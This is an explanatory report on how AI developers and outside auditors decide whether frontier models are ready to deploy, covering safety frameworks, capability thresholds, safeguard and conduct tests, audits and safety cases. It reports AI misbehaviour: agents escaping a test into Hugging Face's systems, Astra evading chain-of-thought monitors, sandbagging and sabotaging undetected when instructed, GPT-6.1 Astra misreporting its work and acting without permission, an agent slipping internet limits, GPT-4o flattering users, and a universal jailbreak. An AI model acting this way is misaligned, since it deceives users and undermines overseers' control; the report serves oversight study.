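# How developers and independent auditors judge whether an AI system is ready to deploy

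## What it means for an AI system to be ready, and who judges it

To call an AI system ready to deploy is to claim that its risks are low enough for it to be used, given its safeguards and its users. For the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, the company that trained the model usually makes this judgement. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test a model, fix what they can, test again and then decide whether to release it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Outsiders check some of the developers' work, and much of the dispute over readiness is about how much they should check.

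*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use, whether by its own staff or by anyone else. By this definition, a coding agent that only the company's own engineers can use is already deployed, so someone has to judge its readiness too. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that would do the auditing it recommends, which is a possible conflict of interest when they argue for more of it.

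### The four parts of the claim

A claim that an AI system is ready to deploy has to specify the system, its safeguards, its users and the acceptable level of risk, because a change in any of these may change whether the claim is true. OpenAI took a similar view in August 2026, when it wrote that it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk.

Anthropic made a fairly complete claim of this kind in a 2025 report on the danger that its models might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) restates it (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities). The claim covers internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with future models within a stated scope, and the stated level of risk is "very low but not negligible". It concerns only the danger that a model acting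 on its own would contribute significantly to some later catastrophe. Whether the same models would help someone make a pathogen needs a separate argument, so a decision to release rests on several such claims.

The acceptable level of risk is probably the hardest part to define. "Very low" isn't a number, and test results can't determine how much risk a company may take on other people's behalf. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, notes that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system is ready.

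### One model, several answers

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the late summer of 2026 shows how much readiness depends on who gets the system and with what protections. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

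In early August, when nobody outside OpenAI was using Astra as a product, the system was ready for some internal uses but not others. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it. Other internal work continued.

By 1 September the company had more evidence. In expert-led tests Astra had chained flaws together to break out of a web browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accordingly placed the model at the Critical level, the first to get that rating, and in the same post the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release. But the release it planned differed by audience:

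- A small group of alpha testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work first. An access programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend it to more people doing defensive work.
- Everyone else would get a default version that refuses more, with classifiers watching for abuse and a monitor that can halt a task. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a still broader range of requests.

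The capability results in that OpenAI post come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so they do not describe what an ordinary customer would get. OpenAI also reported that, in its safeguard tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring have to deal with the attempts that the model does not refuse.

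OpenAI considered two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions, and noted that the second exists inside the company as well as outside. Restricting a model to trusted employees greatly reduces the first danger but does very little to reduce the second, so internal use can't be assumed safe by default. This is the company's own account of its decision. In August OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but the September post cites no outside body's conclusion on whether the safeguards were good enough.

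### Capability, compliance and usefulness

Readiness is different from capability, which is what a system can do. A high score on a hacking test shows that a system needs strong safeguards, but not whether its safeguards work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both the cyber abilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. After six hours of expert effort, the institute had a universal jailbreak, a method that lets users get around the protections. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute was unable to test that set-up properly, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI's own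 tests are still evidence, but nobody independent could confirm the most important part of its claim, that the final safeguards worked.

Compliance, meaning whether a developer followed the rules that apply to it, is also different from safety. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that various rules cover and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or its part in a user's self-harm. A developer could satisfy both laws without showing anything about those harms. It could also break a rule, for example by missing a filing deadline, even though its system is safe.

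Readiness also includes usefulness, which is what many customers mean when they ask whether a product is ready. Safeguards often make a system less useful. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Some failures affect both usefulness and safety. An agent that writes a poor summary is just less useful, but one that permanently deletes critical files also causes the kind of harm that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for.

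### Evaluation, assessment and audit

People use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely, which can make a modest check sound thorough. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming one specific claim. For example, running a model through a set of hacking problems is evaluation, while checking that the monitors a company described in public are switched on is verification. An assessment may involve either or both.

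An audit is narrower: an independent assessment against stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy. Brundage and colleagues set the bar for a frontier AI audit higher still, by requiring deep and secure access to non-public information. By that definition, they wrote, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. (Slightly awkwardly, they also count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, so the boundary is not all that sharp.)

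In an undated clarification, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to deploy. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

The other distinction that matters is who does the work and who draws the conclusion. In first-party work the developer's own staff do both. In contracted work outsiders supply labour or expertise and the developer decides what it all adds up to. Third-party work, in the sense that matters for readiness, means that an outside body reaches its own conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) puts three rather different activities under the heading of third-party collaboration, and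 they do not all fit that description equally well:

- For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology experts tried out scenarios of their own on a version of the model that answers even harmful requests, and scored how much it would help a novice. The scores fed into OpenAI's own assessment, which makes this closer to contracted work.
- In independent evaluations, outside groups apply their own methods to an early version of a model and arrive at their own claim about what it can do.
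- In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's experiments without repeating them.

METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tried to find out whether a malicious actor could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, past OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines kept the review's scope narrow, and METR had to submit its published summary to OpenAI for approval.

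Payment does not clearly separate these cases. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline it. METR takes no money for its risk assessments but accepts model access and usage credits from the companies. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. Working this way avoids the developer's influence, but the evaluator has to do without the developer's information. Most outside evaluators have a similar limitation because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they get only the access that ordinary users have.

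### Who takes part

Developers hold most of the evidence and decide whether to deploy. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why developers' own checks tend to fall short. Developers can't fully anticipate the outside risks of what they build, and the people judging whether a model is too risky work for a company that is also competing on speed and market position. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and advocates of auditing agree.

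A few research groups, most of them non-profit, appear repeatedly among the outside assessors. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project Beth Barnes started after leaving OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It focuses on what models can do autonomously and, increasingly, on companies' own arguments about risk. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests, which check that a model behaves as intended, are good enough. SecureBio works on biological risk and built a test of virology skills that OpenAI has used.

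Commercial assessors are newer at this level. The consulting firm Accenture, working through its AI business Faculty, became the first company Anthropic named as an evaluator working inside the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic funds the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the testing related to national security. CAISI has evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Both institutes work with the company under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under such an agreement, an institute can test only what the developer allows.

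Regulators and law officers can compel developers to act, though often after the fact. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The public bears the consequences of deployment decisions but sees the least of the evidence. Most of what it sees comes from system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

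### From GPT-4 to assessors inside the company

Outside testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities became visible in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals had tested several early versions, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further on particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and access to the final version. Voluntary commitments followed. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that their models would undergo internal and external testing before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, an idea that developers turned into capability thresholds. Governments also began testing models.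 US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards.

All of this centred on the moment before a public launch. In January 2025 METR argued that such testing was not an adequate way to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous before its release. A pilot based on that argument began in February 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. That summer a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pressure on developers to give outsiders access then grew quickly. On 15 October six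 METR staff began working at Anthropic's offices with access close to an employee's, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. It linked these arrangements to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

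As part of the OpenAI programme, Transluce plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide that a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Outside assessors have mostly examined models and paid much less attention to how companies make that decision.

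## How a developer decides that its own model is ready

The large developers follow much the same sequence. They name the harms that worry them, work out how capable a model would have to be to cause one, and test whether the new model is that capable. Next they test the safeguards and how the model itself behaves, then write up the results for someone senior to review. If that person approves, they release the model in stages and keep monitoring it.

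OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe how the company decides whether a model is ready. METR compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them include conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short. But the companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done.

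### Naming the harms

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose thresholds the company later applied to Astra, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). To be included, a danger must be measurable and severe, and there must be a plausible way for the model to cause the harm. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

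OpenAI sets such a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, but this excludes many other risks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its list because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and ordinary product safety work. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had similar products and similar information, but they disagreed about whether the same danger should be able to delay a release.

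The requirement that a danger be measurable is more awkward. OpenAI puts dangers it can't yet measure well into "research categories", which it mainly promises to study. In 2025 these included a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, undermine its own safeguards and deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). The categories have some force, since a model already highly capable in one of the three main areas needs a report on safeguards against misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions). But none of them can trigger a halt on its own, and all of them appeared in OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026.

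### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI defines two levels for each area. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and one at Critical opens a route with no real precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 would have. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can engineer or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic draws a similar line between CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

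These thresholds are based on a model's abilities rather than its risk. Nobody knows how to estimate with any confidence the probability that a model will contribute to an epidemic, but a company can test whether it helps people troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Such a test doesn't directly show whether the model will lead to harm, so the company has to argue separately that the ability won't do so with the planned safeguards in place.

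OpenAI measures a model's help against a fixed 2021 baseline. If it instead used whatever was already on the market, each release by any company would make the next model look less dangerous. The self-improvement thresholds also have a fixed baseline. A model reaches Critical if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generational advance in a fifth of the time one took in 2024.

### Testing what the model can do

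OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. These tests take few enough resources to run on every covered release, and OpenAI adopted them partly because it was releasing models more often. It also uses slower methods it calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations, to check whether the automated scores correctly indicate if the model has reached a threshold.

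In both cases, testers try to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. They test a version that almost never refuses, run it at its strongest settings, and give it the best available software for using tools. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

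OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, weighs all the evidence, not just test scores. It can find that a model has crossed the threshold or hasn't, or ask for more tests. When the evidence is unclear, a company can assume that the model has crossed it. OpenAI did so for cybersecurity when it began planning as though each new model could reach High. Anthropic based its 2024 sketches of possible safety arguments on a model that might be unable to cause a catastrophe, but whose developers can't rule it out. If a model treated this way turns out to be harmless, legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions, but that seems better than discovering a dangerous ability after release.

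### Testing the safeguards and the model's conduct

OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it dropped this approach as flawed. A model that refuses hacking questions will do badly on a hacking test even if an attacker could get around its refusals. The company now lists the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform.

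OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people given access won't misuse it. Evidence for the first argument might be how much effort expert attackers need to break the model's refusals. Evidence for the second might be how many accounts those attackers can open without detection, or how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak. Refusals also hinder legitimate security researchers. Vetting users avoids this problem, but the company then has to rely on its judgement of whom to trust.

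*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, raises what is probably the most important objection to this part, which is that OpenAI does not state what level of assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own committee judges what is sufficient. Two releases could both meet this standard while leaving very different amounts of risk.

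Conduct tests check what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Developers can build a tempting situation, called a honeypot, in which the model could cheat or break into something to finish its task. They can also run the model on real work from the company's logs and count the actions that monitors flag. Honeypots can test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Replayed work is more realistic but may rarely include a serious temptation.

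### Writing it up and signing it off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a capabilities report and a safeguards report that describes the remaining risk. OpenAI also publishes a system card, which it can redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case is more demanding than a system card, which can report many test results and leave readers to work out what they show together. The writer of a safety case has to state the conclusion and show how each piece of evidence supports it, which makes gaps in the argument easier to find.

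*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer might make. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If that no longer holds, the developer can argue that controls would stop the model, or that the model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Frontier developers have mostly relied on the first argument. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence in the areas it tracked. This argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve.

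The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision to deploy and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members, and can decide without the group's participation. The main check on leadership is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information. The board can also reverse a decision, but unless it does, a single executive can approve a release against the advice of the company's safety experts.

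Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case for each critical capability level a model has reached, and one of the company's governance bodies has to find it adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The people who make these decisions all work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies, so the companies differ mostly in how many of them have to agree.

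### Whether a company may lower its own bar

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The argument for this clause is that one company's caution achieves little once others offer the same dangerous help. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and a rival with a similar clause could respond by weakening its safeguards further.

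Competitors also affect the decision outside the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this, so competitors' behaviour could influence a release without anyone outside the company knowing.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that version 3 of its policy dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is some merit to the argument that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the pressure to cut corners is greatest when competition is close, so the change removes the commitment to pause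 when outsiders would most want it. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. So none of the three companies has promised to keep to its standards regardless of what its competitors do.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company was already dealing with July's break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and had paused some frontier training for two weeks to secure its research systems.

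The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have been at Critical, the company was still rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

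OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes what the company did in the meantime. It kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Smaller runs continued, but much of the Astra work that it had paused earlier in the month had to wait until engineers could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

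Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly the rule is read. OpenAI could cite the pauses and the new security requirements in its defence, and it had not formally found Astra to be Critical before 1 September. In the post announcing the finding, it said that safeguards at that level must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems, and rapidly detect and contain harmful acts by the model itself. But it did not say how reliable a safeguard must be to count as robust, and the large training run had restarted four days before the announcement. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the standard while it was already working to meet it, but a stricter reader would say that it should have stopped development completely until the standard was in writing.

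The capability tests became progressively harder. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened operating system, where it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Because the Critical threshold is about finding unknown flaws, the expert testing is stronger evidence than the perfect score.

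OpenAI reported large improvements in Astra's conduct. It made honeypots from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running when they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to permit an action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, monitors flagged Astra for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

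The most worrying result in the same overview is that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. It could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The monitors rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a fair point about how likely the behaviour is, but monitors are there to catch the model when it does misbehave, and the evidence that they would catch Astra was weaker than it had been for Sol. The argument for releasing Astra therefore depended more on the tests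 of its conduct than a similar argument for Sol would have.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the planned limits on cyber work, Astra would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A staged release lets the company learn from real use before everyone has the model, and widening access later is much easier than withdrawing it. The monitors that can halt a task covered all use of Astra that involves tools, which OpenAI said took significant computing power. In its posts of 1 and 3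 September, OpenAI did not say who had accepted the remaining risk.

OpenAI (2026) kept changing Astra's system card after the release. On 22 September it logged corrections to some of Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had set the test up wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a new product made of always-on agents that run on Astra. The framework allows a company to reuse old evidence in this way, which avoids a lot of repeated work. But the evidence has to fit the new use, and an always-on agent has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that waits for a question.

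### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose report thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive than Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

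OpenAI released Astra, which had just crossed its highest cyber threshold, but held back the next model, GPT-6.1, for lying about its work. These decisions are consistent if readiness depends on whether the company can contain a model's abilities, and not only on how dangerous they are. OpenAI may have believed that it could contain Astra's abilities, while GPT-6.1's behaviour weakened one of the things that containment depended on. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

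This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, even after the company has spent a great deal on the model. It is weaker evidence that they would stop the release of a model that customers badly wanted, because an agent that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Sam Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. The harder test would be a model that does its job very well but is unsafe in a way its users never notice.

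### What the company's own testers can do

Developers have good reasons for doing most of this work themselves, because their testers can do things that an outsider with an ordinary customer account cannot. They can use versions of the model that do not refuse requests, check it at many points during training, run it on thousands of real tasks from inside the company, read its full chain of thought and look at its internal activity. OpenAI's newer monitoring begins with detectors that check this internal activity for every piece of text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

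In-house testers are also faster. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of its first strong results on Astra, which would be difficult if each result had to go through a contract with an outside body. When a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert during training, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A developer's staff also know how they trained the model, so when a test fails they have a better chance of finding the cause and fixing it. Some evidence, such as a working attack on an unrepaired flaw, is dangerous and is safer with fewer people. OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to the outside partners running its riskier tests.

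These advantages help a company find problems, but it can find a problem and still release the model. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the Astra system card, and then resigned. In an essay quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies building this technology are not nearly careful enough, and that the answer lies in their culture more than in particular rules or laws. He could see the evidence and what the company did with it unusually well, but this is one person's judgement, and it doesn't show that any particular release was wrong.

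### GPT-4o and the testers who thought something was off

The clearest case of a company seeing a warning and shipping anyway is a minor one by the standards of the frameworks. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the automated tests had looked good and that a small group of trial users had seemed to like the new version, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update.

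OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even without a firm measurement. Its process had given weight only to what it had already thought to measure, and user approval was a particularly bad guide because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI did have a reason to discount vague unease, since very little would ever ship if unease could always stop a release, and a company needs some way to tell a useful hunch from a matter of taste. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because flattery falls far short of its definition of severe harm. OpenAI seems to have learned something by the time of GPT-6.1 Astra, when a complaint about behaviour did stop the release, though by then it had tests for that behaviour.

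### Risks that arise before release

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its release, and OpenAI has since reported examples. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff started using it, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

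OpenAI took this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from use, and it did find the problems while few people were exposed to them. But gradual release makes the first users part of the test, so someone needs to decide beforehand that the model is safe enough for them.

The written rules cover this earlier decision unevenly. Under the 2025 framework, a model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI requires strong security during development but safeguards against misuse only before external release. This makes some sense if one trusts the staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI also did not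 monitor every training run or internal use involving tools. It concentrated on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

Training carries its own risks because a model in reinforcement learning may run code and use tools long before it is finished. In September 2026, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions, and the company paused training of its most capable models. A release review could not have prevented this because it happened before there was a model to release.

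### Safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

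Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, for places where cheating earns a reward, and penalise models that exploit them. They should measure whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition at which further work must stop. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest, leaving monitors with less evidence. Developers should also use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. Monitors should be able to pause the run automatically if they detect serious misbehaviour.

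The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give the proposed approvals, and staff could record dissent. That could give safety staff more weight than they have under the 2025 framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group only recommends, although all the approvers would still be inside the company. thezvi, who welcomed the guidelines, would also have included the board and members of the technical staff. He wanted developers to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it, and doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That doubt seems justified for any list of precautions, because a company can carry out every item and still lack an argument that the risks it hasn't thought of are small.

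The September guidelines cover training only. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process with three stages: research in sealed environments, use by staff, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In research, where OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains access to more of the world, OpenAI has to rely more on the model to behave well. The three-stage process closes much of the gap before release, at least on paper. But OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" look at these decisions, so a model could apparently move between stages without either of them examining it.

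## What a passed test proves

Most of the evidence in a decision to deploy is tests the model has passed, whether the developer or an outside body ran them. A pass never rules out failure completely. In simple cases, evaluators can calculate how high the failure rate could still be, but for frontier models it is often unclear whether the test measured the right thing.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does the harmful thing they are looking for. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result this long would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound:

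p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean runs, far more than anyone can do when each test takes hours. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 Codex tasks for Astra. If a harmful act never appeared in them, it could still happen as often as once in every 18,000 tasks.

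The formula also depends on the runs resembling real use. Rewording one question 300 times is closer to doing one run than 300. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests gives little assurance if the attacker can find the few that make the system fail.

Tests for dangerous abilities are different, because a single success shows that the model can do the task. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced that April, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

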